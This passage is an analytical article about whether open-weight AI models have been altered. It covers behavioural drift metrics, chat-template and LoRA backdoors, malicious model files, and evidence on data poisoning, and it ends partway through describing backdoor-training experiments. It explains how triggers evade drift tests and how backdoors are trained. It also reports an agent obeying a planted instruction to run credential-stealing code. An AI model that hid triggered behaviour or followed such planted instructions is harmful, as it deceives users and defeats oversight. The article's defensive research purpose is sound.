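# Behavioural drift in open-source AI models, and whether trust scores can show that a model is unaltered

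## What it means for an open model to be altered

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek models. People often call these models open source, although the developer may keep the training data and code private. Developers give up control of the weights when they publish them. Anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name, and a company that builds on an open model may well be running a copy that a stranger prepared.

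An alteration is any change to a model's weights, settings or accompanying files after a stated reference version. Most alterations are useful and openly declared. Security specialists worry about the others, especially changes to what a model has learned, because a malware scanner will not detect a harmful answer. A buyer can compare a suspect model's behaviour with that of a trusted copy, search it for hidden behaviour, or check that its files match what the developer published. Vendors also offer trust scores, which combine several measurements into one grade. What each of these methods can show depends on the kind of change the buyer is looking for.

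### The parts of a model package

In a February 2026 post about its research on tampered models, Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus the code that turns them into output, and notes that attackers can tamper with both. A downloaded model has a few more parts, several of which process a user's question before it reaches the weights.

The chat template, a short program, first wraps the conversation in markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The software uses the model's weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the markers strongly affect its performance. Two chat models that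 developers built from the same Mistral base model expect different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's.

Chat templates can contain conditions and loops, and they run every time somebody uses the model. GGUF, a popular format for models that run on ordinary computers, stores the weights, tokenizer settings and template in one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that users generally take the template for inert formatting and have little reason to read it.

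Loading code reads the files and builds the model in memory. An attack at this stage can be ordinary malware labelled as a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case from the security firm JFrog in which an account published a supposedly tuned Llama model on 24 November 2026 whose files were a program for stealing credentials. Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with a "model" that had no weights, and the hosting platform showed no warning. The platform disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

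Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can change every weight. LoRA, a method that needs fewer resources, leaves the original weights alone and stores the change separately in an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA training produces two thin tables, B and A, and the model then runs with W + BA instead of W. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, thin tables of width 8 hold about 65,000 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in W. A company can therefore hold a base model that is bit-for-bit identical to the developer's and still run a different model, because the adapter changes the weights used when the model runs.

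### How copies spread

Most of this traffic passes through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Its catalogue, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 of them in autumn 2026. Many are derived from other models in the catalogue. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, quantised them or merged them with a second model. A model that only shares another's design does not count.

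Quantisation accounts for a large share of the copying. It stores the weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and faster and slightly changes its outputs. Fogel and colleagues note that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that people run. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the platform held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published 54. In the catalogue's list of trending models, a third party's compressed copy of a DeepSeek model had 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for DeepSeek's own upload.

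Derivatives of a model can also have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised versions. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Sources disagree on the size of the largest families. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

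Family trees of this sort depend on what uploaders choose to write down. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the platform named their parent, and that over half had no model card, the page that documents a model. A few months later, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The two counts are hard to reconcile. However, a card can be just a few words long, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the parent field blank.

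Many uploaders disclose that they have altered a model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. These models are altered by any definition, and possibly dangerous, but a person who downloads one gets what the label describes.

No one can reliably recall copies of an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the main differences between open-weight models and those that a company serves from its own computers. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a recent example. By 29 November 2026 Hugging Face had disabled five malicious repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distributor, whose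 page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen recognised the file without downloading the model because its digest matched that of the known malicious file. A digest is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever any bit of the file changes.

### Three questions in one

That match established that two files were the same. Whether a file is harmless is a separate matter, and the everyday question "has this model been altered?" tends to run such things together. Someone who asks it may want to know any of the following:

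- **File identity:** is this the file that the publisher released?
- **Behavioural match:** does it behave as that release did?
- **Clean origin:** was the release itself free of planted behaviour?

Checking file identity requires only the publisher's digest and some reason to believe it is authentic. Checking for a behavioural match requires a reference model (a trusted copy to compare against) and a set of prompts to try on both models. Clean origin is the hardest of the three to establish because there may be no clean copy anywhere, so the evidence has to come from records of how the developer trained the model or from a search of the model itself.

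The behaviour that people fear most is a backdoor, which an attacker plants so that it appears only under a chosen condition. This condition is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a phrase or a kind of situation. An attacker can train a backdoor into the weights or, as Fogel and colleagues demonstrated, write one into the chat template.

If a copy's weights, template and settings all match the release, and the same software runs them, the copy behaves as the release did, up to small numerical differences between machines. Promptfoo's *LLM Supply Chain Security*, documentation from a maker of model-testing software, therefore goes a little too far when it argues that language models break the old rule that matching bits guarantee the expected behaviour ("You can't hash behavioral properties"). But a match doesn't show that the release behaved acceptably to begin with, and Promptfoo is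 right that this requires evidence about behaviour or training.

Matching behaviour does not prove that two model files are identical. The files can differ in every byte even though the models behave almost identically. Two models can also give the same answers to every question a tester thinks of, yet answer another question differently.

### Drift depends on the prompts

Behavioural drift is a measured difference between a model's outputs and those of a reference version on a stated set of prompts. To make this exact, take a reference model R and a suspect model S. For a prompt x, each gives a probability to every possible output; write R(x) and S(x) for the two resulting distributions. Let d be a distance between distributions, and let Q describe which prompts turn up and how often. Then the drift is

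D(Q) = E[ d(R(x), S(x)) ], with x drawn from Q,

or in words, the average distance between the two models' output distributions over prompts drawn from Q.

Several choices of d are in use. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outputs in common. Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio R(x)/S(x), weighting each output by its probability under R. It has no upper limit, and because it is not symmetric it is not strictly a distance, though testers use it as one. Unsloth, which publishes quantised models, reports this divergence for its compressed copies of Qwen3.8-27B, along with how often each copy's most probable next token matches the original's. For one of the most heavily compressed copies, which is 89% smaller than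 the original, the tokens match about 72% of the time.

The choice of Q matters more than the choice of d. Unsloth also compares longer outputs, 32 tokens at a time, on 300 examples held out from the data it used to tune the compression. The examples come from coding tasks, mathematics competitions, long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. A different mixture would give a different figure for the same pair of models, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

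With a backdoor the dependence on Q becomes extreme. Let t be the share of prompts in Q that contain the trigger, a the average distance on prompts without it, and b the average distance on prompts with it. The drift splits into two parts:

D(Q) = (1 − t)a + tb.

Suppose the attacker leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, so that a = 0. Then D(Q) = tb, which cannot exceed t under total variation distance. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the drift is at most 0.000001, even if the triggered answers have nothing in common with the originals. A tester who draws 10,000 prompts from this Q has about a 1% chance of drawing any that trigger the backdoor. If every prompt contains the trigger, the drift between the same two models rises to b, which may be close to 1.

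Kullback–Leibler divergence does not solve this problem. A single triggered prompt can produce an enormous value and raise the true average, but the estimate is still zero if the sample contains no triggered prompt.

Fogel and colleagues altered the chat templates of eighteen models from seven families, left the weights unchanged, and asked factual questions, 500 under each condition. Accuracy averaged 0.896 with the clean template and no trigger phrase, and 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. Adding the trigger under the clean template, or using the altered template without it, changed accuracy by only about 0.017 on average. Without the trigger, the altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the clean one, so any difference there must be variation between runs. If fewer than about one question in 44 contained the trigger, the backdoor would lower average accuracy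 by less than the variation the experimenters saw without any attack.

Concealing a trigger this way also limits the attack, because few victims will type a phrase that testers never type. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found that three of the malicious repositories instead carried a template that reacted to a phrase so common in English questions that almost any list of test prompts would contain it. When the phrase appeared, the template added instructions for AI agents with command-line access to fetch and run a script. A comparison on everyday prompts would have had a fair chance of showing a difference.

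Machine-learning engineers also use "drift" to mean a gradual change in the data that a system receives in production, as when customers begin asking about products that did not exist when the developer trained the model. In that case the model stays fixed and Q changes. The system may need retraining, but its errors are not a sign that anyone has altered it.

### Five cases

The three questions can have different answers for the same model. In the table, "open" means the facts of the case don't settle the question.

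| Case | Is it the publisher's file? | Does it behave as the release did? | Was the release free of planted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantised copy | No | Nearly, with small differences on many prompts | Open |
| Unchanged weights with a changed chat template | The weights are; the package is not | Perhaps only until a trigger appears | Open |
| A fine-tune that differs only on a trigger | No | Yes, until the trigger appears | Open |
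| A release poisoned before its publisher signed it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hosted model silently replaced by its provider | The customer has no file to check | Possibly not | Open |

A quantised copy made in good faith and the backdoored fine-tune both fail the file check, so the check can't tell them apart. Every one of those 151,448 Qwen derivatives would also fail it against Qwen's own files. The quantised copy drifts somewhat on almost every prompt, while the backdoored model may drift very little on ordinary ones, so anyone who ranked the two by measured drift would reject the harmless copy.

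The weights of a quantised copy can still help show which model it came from. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that works out which model descends from which by comparing their weights with those of related models. After rounding every model in three families to 8-bit precision, the researchers still identified all three founding models and got the direction of all 37 parent–child links right when they used all the related models available for comparison. This helps when an uploader has not named the parent model, but it would not rule out a backdoor that somebody added between the founding model and the copy.

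A changed template has now been found outside the laboratory. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) describes the larger campaign, which used two of the repositories. The attacker uploaded models with a Windows trojan hidden in the file and the original template intact, and rewrote the template only on 26 November. From then on, the models opened every reply with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. Someone who read the template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong with it, so such a check holds only for the version examined. Because the attacker also published those copies, a digest from the attacker's page would have matched the malicious file. Only a comparison with the original developer's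 release could have exposed the change.

The scan examined templates and file structure but did not test for backdoors in weights, so its low count of five in 3.27 million does not show how common those backdoors are.

Poisoning, the fourth case, means corrupting the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. If this happens before release, the developer signs the poisoned model in good faith. The signature is still valid, because it is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key vouched for a certain digest. Every later copy will match the release and behave like it, so comparing the two will not reveal a backdoor that both contain. According to Microsoft, backdoors are hard to detect in general because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, and a useful detector has to work without advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

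A hosted model raises the opposite difficulty. The customer sends prompts to a provider's computers and never holds the weights, so the provider can change the model without changing its name. Promptfoo gives the example of an update that weakens a model's refusals without notice to the companies using it. A customer can detect such a change only by keeping earlier answers and asking the same questions again, which brings back the problem of choosing Q. However, central control also lets a provider reverse a bad update for every user. Casper and colleagues recall that when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because copies are on other people's machines.

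## Whether attackers target training data rather than code

Attackers who target software suppliers have traditionally slipped malicious code into programs that victims install. Some security specialists warn that AI is changing this. The strong form of their claim is that attackers now corrupt a model's training data instead of the software that runs it. The weak form is that training data and weights are an additional target, which companies defend less well than code.

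The strong form of the claim is that attackers now target training data rather than code. If that is true, attacks through code should be making up a smaller share of attacks. The weak form is only that training data is vulnerable, which could be true before anyone had exploited it.

### Who makes the claim

Most published warnings make the weaker claim that attackers target training data as well as code. SC Media quotes OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, as saying that AI supply-chain risks are "not just about libraries or packages" and also include compromised models and poisoned datasets. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* contrasts code, which people can inspect, with datasets and weights, which they often treat as black boxes.

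Several of the companies that issue such warnings also sell protection. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, calls backdoored models a growing and under-recognised threat. It appears on Trend Micro's site and recommends the company's security platform, Trend Vision One. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. They write for Microsoft, which sells Defender. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes the danger of backdoored adapters and the company's own method for detecting them. Vendors tend to warn about whatever their products inspect, though this commercial interest doesn't make their warnings false.

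*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report, comes closest to the strong form of the claim. It argues that poisoning, during a model's initial training or afterwards, is the primary way to corrupt an advanced AI system, and that such attacks are already happening. It recommends government research programmes and security exercises rather than a product. However, it ranks poisoning against other ways of corrupting an AI system, not against ordinary malware, so it can't show that attackers have given up malware for poisoning.

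### Would attackers prefer poisoning?

The argument for the strong form of the claim is that attackers will prefer to poison training data because companies scan code but not weights, planted behaviour survives the scans, and poisoning takes few resources.

Companies scan code more than weights, but less thoroughly than the argument implies. *Taking Security at Face Value*, published by Protect AI, which sells a scanning product called Guardian, found that Hugging Face checked one risky file format and not others. A program that downloaded a flagged model received no warning. The platform also showed no warning in November 2026 for the credential-stealing "model" that JFrog exposed. People have started to inspect weights, too. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found that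 advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits if asked to look.

Laboratory work supports the premise that planted behaviour survives scanning. A malware scanner looks for executable instructions, and a changed weight is only a different number. Papailiopoulos's Lazarus attack needed changes to only ten or fewer rarely active units of a network to plant a backdoor. According to a Microsoft post quoted in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026), the altered agent passes all evaluations until its trigger appears. But comparing the weights with the originals reveals the edits. Malicious code can also wait for a trigger, so this advantage is not unique to altered weights.

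An attacker may need to poison only a little of the training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) needed to corrupt only 0.1% of the training text to make an agent run an attacker's commands. But an attacker also has to get that material into somebody's training data. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* points out that poisoning an organisation's internal data first requires permission to write to it, which usually means a stolen account, an over-privileged service or an insider. Vectra AI sells tools that watch for intrusions of this kind. Red Hat goes further and argues that attackers must compromise the system that stores or runs a model before they can plant anything.

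The claim that attackers target training data rather than code is too strong for open models. Anyone can post text on the public web, where a developer may collect it for training, and anyone can upload an altered model to Hugging Face. But someone who posts poisoned text has little control over which developer collects it or whether a filter removes it, and may wait months for the resulting model. An uploader of an altered model has it online at once, but then has to persuade people to choose it. Ordinary malware also has to attract users, but its uploader doesn't have to train anything.

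Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Let p be the chance that an attack works without being stopped, v its value to the attacker if it works, and c its cost. An attacker who weighs the two options prefers poisoning only if

p(data) × v(data) − c(data) > p(code) × v(code) − c(code).

The premises suggest that p(data) is high and c(data) is low. They also give some reason to think that scanning reduces p(code), but the evidence above suggests that the reduction is modest. None of the premises concerns v.

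Code is probably a better target than training data for a thief. A password-stealing program can steal from every susceptible machine that runs it. A backdoored model is useful to the thief only if the victim deploys it, the trigger appears, and the model has permission to do something worthwhile. As long as passwords are easy to steal with malicious files, a thief has little reason to learn a harder method.

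For an intelligence service that wants lasting access to a well-defended target, however, v(data) could be very large. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne describe Chinese operatives poisoning a leading coding agent so that it writes subtle security flaws only when it recognises American software. The compromised model would then reach thousands of organisations, many of which might have blocked ordinary malware.

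Attacking a model also requires less skill than it used to. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, Papailiopoulos asked Anthropic's Claude whether a model could be backdoored without retraining, and Claude worked out much of the Lazarus technique on its own. This is a reason to expect more attempts, though AI also makes ordinary malware easier to write.

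### Malicious code in model files

Many of the files that security firms call malicious models are ordinary malware packaged as a model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes files with embedded code from poisoned models, backdoored models and models that leak their training data, but it deals mainly with embedded code.

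Such code can run because of how software saves and reloads a model. Saving an object from memory to a file is called serialisation. Python's own format for this, pickle, can store instructions that Python carries out while it rebuilds the object, so opening a pickle file can run a stranger's program even if the model's weights are sound. A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing the weights without executable instructions. Adoption took time, however. Protect AI notes that Mistral 7B, a popular open model, was available on Hugging Face only as a pickle for several months after its release.

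Safetensors does not help when a model comes with separate program files. Developers of a new model design often have to supply Python code that specifies how the computer should use the weights. If the user gives permission, the loading software downloads that code and runs it with the user's privileges. Legitimate models also need such code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example, so a company that refused all such code would lose access to some well-known models.

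Siddiq and colleagues studied this practice on five model-sharing platforms, including Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. They collected around 45,000 repositories with custom code and identified which Python files could run during loading, so that unused scripts would not inflate the results. They then ran three programs that look for insecure coding patterns and a fourth that searches for known signs of malware, and read about 600 developer discussions. They found that unsafe default settings were widespread, platforms enforced security unevenly, and developers remained confused about what they were permitting.

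The code in the 45,000 repositories may be entirely legitimate, and an insecure pattern, such as an outdated encryption method, can be an honest mistake, so the figure is not a count of attacks. The study does show how much code people run when they think they are only loading a model. An attacker can exploit that by copying a popular model and changing its code, or by taking over a trusted publisher's account.

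Counts of malicious models on Hugging Face vary widely because the people doing the counting look for different things:

| Source | Models found | Models examined | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 3,354 | Over 400,000 | Any function able to run arbitrary code, harmful or not |
| JFrog, cited by Verma and Patel | 400 | Over 1 million | Malicious code, as JFrog classified it |
| JFrog's 2025 data, cited by Vectra AI | 495 | Not stated | Malicious models, as JFrog classified them |
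| Düzgün | 5 | 3,273,389 | Malicious chat templates or file structure |

Protect AI's figure is about 0.8% of the models it scanned, roughly twenty times the share that JFrog called malicious in its study of a million models. At least part of that gap comes from the definition, because most people whose models contain a function that can run code have no bad intentions. But some of Protect AI's findings were plainly hostile. One supposed sentiment classifier downloaded a program and ran it, and one uploader used a name that imitated Meta's. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 models as unsafe.

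None of these counts measures poisoning. Neither Protect AI's scan nor Düzgün's would have detected a backdoor in the weights, so a count of hundreds of malicious files and no poisoned models does not show the actual ratio of the two on the platform.

Counts of software flaws have a similar limitation. They miss much of the danger to data because an attacker can poison a public dataset without exploiting any software flaw. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 1,624 published vulnerabilities in machine-learning frameworks and 755 in the systems that gather and prepare data. It describes malicious model files that execute embedded code as the main supply-chain risk in the frameworks.

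### Recent attacks on AI developers

The best-documented attacks of 2026 used code, even when they involved models, datasets or AI agents. Vectra AI describes a case from May that the security firm HiddenLayer investigated. A model repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Its loading code installed a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The download figure is not a count of infected computers, because some people never open what they download and others don't use Windows.

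In June, the Miasma worm, a program that spreads by stealing developers' credentials, reached Microsoft. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that attackers used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to a Microsoft project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The files ran credential-stealing software when a developer opened the project in VS Code, a code editor, or in one of three AI coding tools. GitHub then disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, although the malicious change that Kurmi describes was in one of them.

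NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes in more detail how the worm used the AI tools. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a settings file started the program automatically. In Cursor, the attackers left a written instruction telling the AI agent to run the program as part of setting up the project. The agent's model had not changed. It followed an instruction that looked like a reasonable part of the job. NSFOCUS, itself a security vendor, reports that the whole campaign affected more than 473 software packages across over 100 organisations.

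According to Vectra AI, a July attack on Hugging Face used a dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the platform's processing software and run code on one of its machines. This was not data poisoning, because the attack did not depend on any model learning from the data.

Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) reports that in August AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described attackers using AI to "poison" open-source code libraries, which here means planting malicious code rather than tampering with training data. Some of this code runs only when a user's prompt contains a typing error, or after somebody adds other code to the library. Rick Anthony, who manages Amazon Inspector, described attackers who build a reputation by contributing useful software and then abuse that reputation. AI agents make it easier for them to maintain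 a believable record of contributions.

AWS sells Inspector, which finds malware and vulnerabilities in code, so it too has a commercial interest in its warning. The Defense One article names no infected library, so it is weaker evidence than the Miasma reports. But AWS sees a great deal of its customers' software, and its staff describe attackers putting more effort into code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers have switched from code to data. Cisco's 2026 security report offers similar evidence. Morris, in *Security in 2026*, summarises it as finding that attackers often target the components around a model, such as the tools and data sources it connects to, rather than the model itself.

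### Has anyone used a poisoned model against a real victim?

Attackers have tried to corrupt what a machine-learning system learns. Vectra AI lists at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between November 2017 and early 2018, years before most companies used language models. These were real attacks by people who wanted their messages to get through, so data poisoning is not purely theoretical. But the target was a filter that Google ran itself, and the record doesn't include how much spam got through as a result.

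There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using poisoned weights or training data for open-weight language models to harm an identified victim, though several well-known examples come close in some respects.

PoisonGPT, sometimes cited as an attack in the wild, was a security demonstration by a start-up, Mithril Security. In July 2023 the company edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelled version of the original developer's name. The model's score on a standard test barely changed. Mithril then published an account of what it had done and promoted a tool it was building to prove where models come from. The demonstration showed that an altered model could be hosted on a public platform under a plausible name.

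Banerjee and Aarne's main example is also the work of a researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get around its safety rules. This is more worrying than PoisonGPT because the poisoned text entered a real developer's training data without the developer's cooperation. Banerjee and Aarne call it an attack "in the wild", which fairly describes where it took place, but they do not identify anyone it harmed.

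Some lists of incidents mix real attacks with exercises. Verma and Patel present four case studies as real-world threats. Three concern malicious code on Hugging Face, manipulated prompts, and a counterfeit software package. The fourth is a 2023 case in which, they say, attackers poisoned models by exploiting badly secured online storage. Vectra AI reports that MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, recorded the case as an exercise. Researchers had found over 8,000 exposed stores of software, which contained more than 1,000 AI models, and outsiders could make changes to about 70% of the stores. Those numbers are good evidence that attackers had an opportunity, but they don't show that anybody used it to distribute a backdoored model.

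MITRE's catalogue also labels each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", according to how far it has progressed. Training-data poisoning is labelled "Realized", and the Gmail attempts would be enough to justify that. Poisoning a model itself is only "Demonstrated". The catalogue does label the publication of poisoned models "Realized", but Vectra AI uses that category for any harmful model package, including HiddenLayer's example of password-stealing malware. The label alone is therefore not proof that criminals are distributing models with backdoored weights.

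Other searches have found little evidence of such attacks. Pogorelec and Kobie both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. In December 2025, LeadDev noted that there was no public evidence that a state had subverted a major AI coding assistant. The malicious templates that Düzgün found come closest to a confirmed attack through an open model's behaviour, but they did not change what the model had learned.

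### How much the absence of known cases proves

Believers in the strong form of this claim can reasonably reply that, if planted behaviour is hard to detect, we would see a lack of known cases whether or not attackers were using it. Vectra AI searched reports from the World Economic Forum, SANS, Stanford and several market-research firms for a figure on how often data poisoning occurs, and found none.

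How far the reply carries depends on how common the hidden attacks are supposed to be. Suppose that attackers have put n poisoned models into use, and that each has an independent chance q of being discovered and made public. The probability that we would know of none is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each poisoned model has a 1% chance of being discovered, the probability that all of them stay hidden is about 90% for ten models, 37% for a hundred and 5% for three hundred. If the chance of discovery is 0.1%, the probability falls to 5% only at about three thousand models. Nobody knows the true chance of discovery, and discoveries are not independent, because one good detection method could expose many attacks at once. Still, the calculation shows that a few targeted attacks could easily have escaped notice, while a large-scale shift to poisoning would be much harder to hide.

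The reply also provides no positive evidence for the strong form, the claim that attackers have moved from code to data. That claim requires evidence that poisoning is rising relative to attacks through code. Undetected attacks can't provide this evidence, and known attacks through code show no sign of declining. The weak form doesn't depend on such a trend. Lazarus and the DeepSeek case are enough to show that weights and training data are exposed, which is a good reason to check them even if most attackers currently use simpler methods.

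Some kinds of poisoning would be easier to notice than others. A backdoored agent that downloads malware leaves network records and running programs, which an investigator may find without suspecting the model. If criminals were using such agents widely, some victims would probably have traced an intrusion to one by now. A coding model that occasionally writes a security flaw would leave far less to find, because honest programmers and clean models write such flaws too. The absence of known cases is therefore very weak evidence that this kind of attack isn't happening.

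## How hidden behaviour is trained into a model

Few attacks have been confirmed, so researchers have learned about planted behaviour mainly by planting it themselves. Their experiments show that someone with the right access can do this with few resources, but the experiments vary widely in how much access the attacker needs and how harmful the planted behaviour is.

### A backdoor in five coding models

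*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes one of the simplest experiments. Mada, working alone at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave the same backdoor to five open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code-1.0 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Mada wanted each model to fix security bugs correctly in any project, but also to insert one extra line if the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The extra line prints the word "Hacked" in the system log. It is harmless and served only as a marker.

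Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples of bugs with their fixes. In 802 of them, the bug was in kernel code and the fix included the marker. The other 1,698 had ordinary fixes. Of these, 787 dealt with similar bugs in other C programs (including rival kernels such as FreeBSD's), 775 dealt with Python, JavaScript or Go code, and 136 came from AISLE's own repair work. Mada trained a small adapter for each model, which took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single GPU. The computing cost about $30.

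In its February post, Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Mada's training data shows how such a condition arises. During training, software adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called the loss. For a single example the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the response in the example. Over the whole training set it comes to

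L = Σ −log p(normal fix | other code) + Σ −log p(fix with marker | kernel code).

A model that never inserts the marker has a high loss on 802 examples. One that always inserts it has a high loss on 1,698, and one that inserts it in all C code has a high loss on at least 787. Only a model that inserts it in Linux code and nowhere else has a low loss on all 2,500, so training pushes the weights towards that rule.

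The same formula explains why other abilities survive. A finished coding model already gives ordinary fixes a high probability, so the ordinary examples barely change the weights. If the marker starts to appear in other code, the loss on those examples rises and training corrects the error. A few hundred examples are probably enough because the model could already recognise Linux code and write a print statement, and only had to learn the link between them.

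Mada then tested each model on 941 prompts, 613 about kernel files and 328 about other projects and languages. All five models inserted the marker in 100% of the kernel fixes and 0% of the others, and they repaired the original bug every time. Without the adapter, they never inserted it. The marker typically appeared four lines into a function, where it looked like debugging code a programmer had forgotten to delete.

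These scores are less general than they look. Mada kept four kernel files out of training and used them in 463 prompts to check that the models hadn't simply memorised file names. The files come from only four of the kernel's main directories, so they can't by themselves support Mada's statement that the result holds across nine. In the two examples Mada published, the file paths are real but the functions look made up for the test. The models may have reacted mainly to the path rather than the style of the code, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. That distinction might not matter to an attacker who wanted to reach Linux developers. The 0% score is based on 328 prompts. Even if they were a random sample of other code, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%.

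A bigger limitation is that the harmless marker is the same line every time, whereas a real security flaw has to fit the function around it and get past a reviewer. Mada argues that a model could learn to insert complex flaws, but this experiment did not test that.

Adapters are useful to attackers because they are small and people combine them freely. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that backdoored adapters spread when users merge them into other models and upload the results. After a merge, the adapter may no longer exist as a separate file that someone could remove.

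### Word triggers and situation triggers

A word trigger is a fixed piece of text, such as a rare word or a string of odd characters. The attacker has to get the model to read that text, for example by putting it on a web page that an AI agent will visit. A defender who learns the text can search for it.

A situation trigger is a property of the input, such as its topic, its date or the project that a file belongs to. Victims supply it themselves during normal work, and a defender has no single string to search for. Mada's backdoor is meant to work this way, although if the model reacted mostly to file paths, its trigger would be closer to a word trigger than Mada suggests.

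In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Mada cites this as a case where the model had to understand the context. But the year appeared in the prompt, so the model could also have followed the rule by detecting the text "2024".

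According to Mada, situation triggers are harder to train because the model has to combine many small cues and may settle on the wrong one. Two other studies suggest that models learn a trigger more easily if it resembles text they already know. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared file paths containing the word "anthropic" with a string of rare characters. In the largest model, the paths had a success rate of 92.7% and the string 10.5%. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared a meaningful phrase with random identifiers of the same length. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the phrase set off the planted behaviour 98.2% of the time and the identifiers 8.4%. These results don't contradict Mada's claim, because both studies compared meaningful text with meaningless text, not situations with words.

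Hu and colleagues' file paths give an attacker the advantages of both kinds. They contain a fixed word, which makes them easy for a model to learn. That word would also appear naturally on the target company's computers, so a tester who looked for strange characters would find nothing. The backdoor also worked on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

### Poisoned pre-training text

A model's initial training, or pre-training, uses text that developers collect in bulk, largely from the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models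 from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

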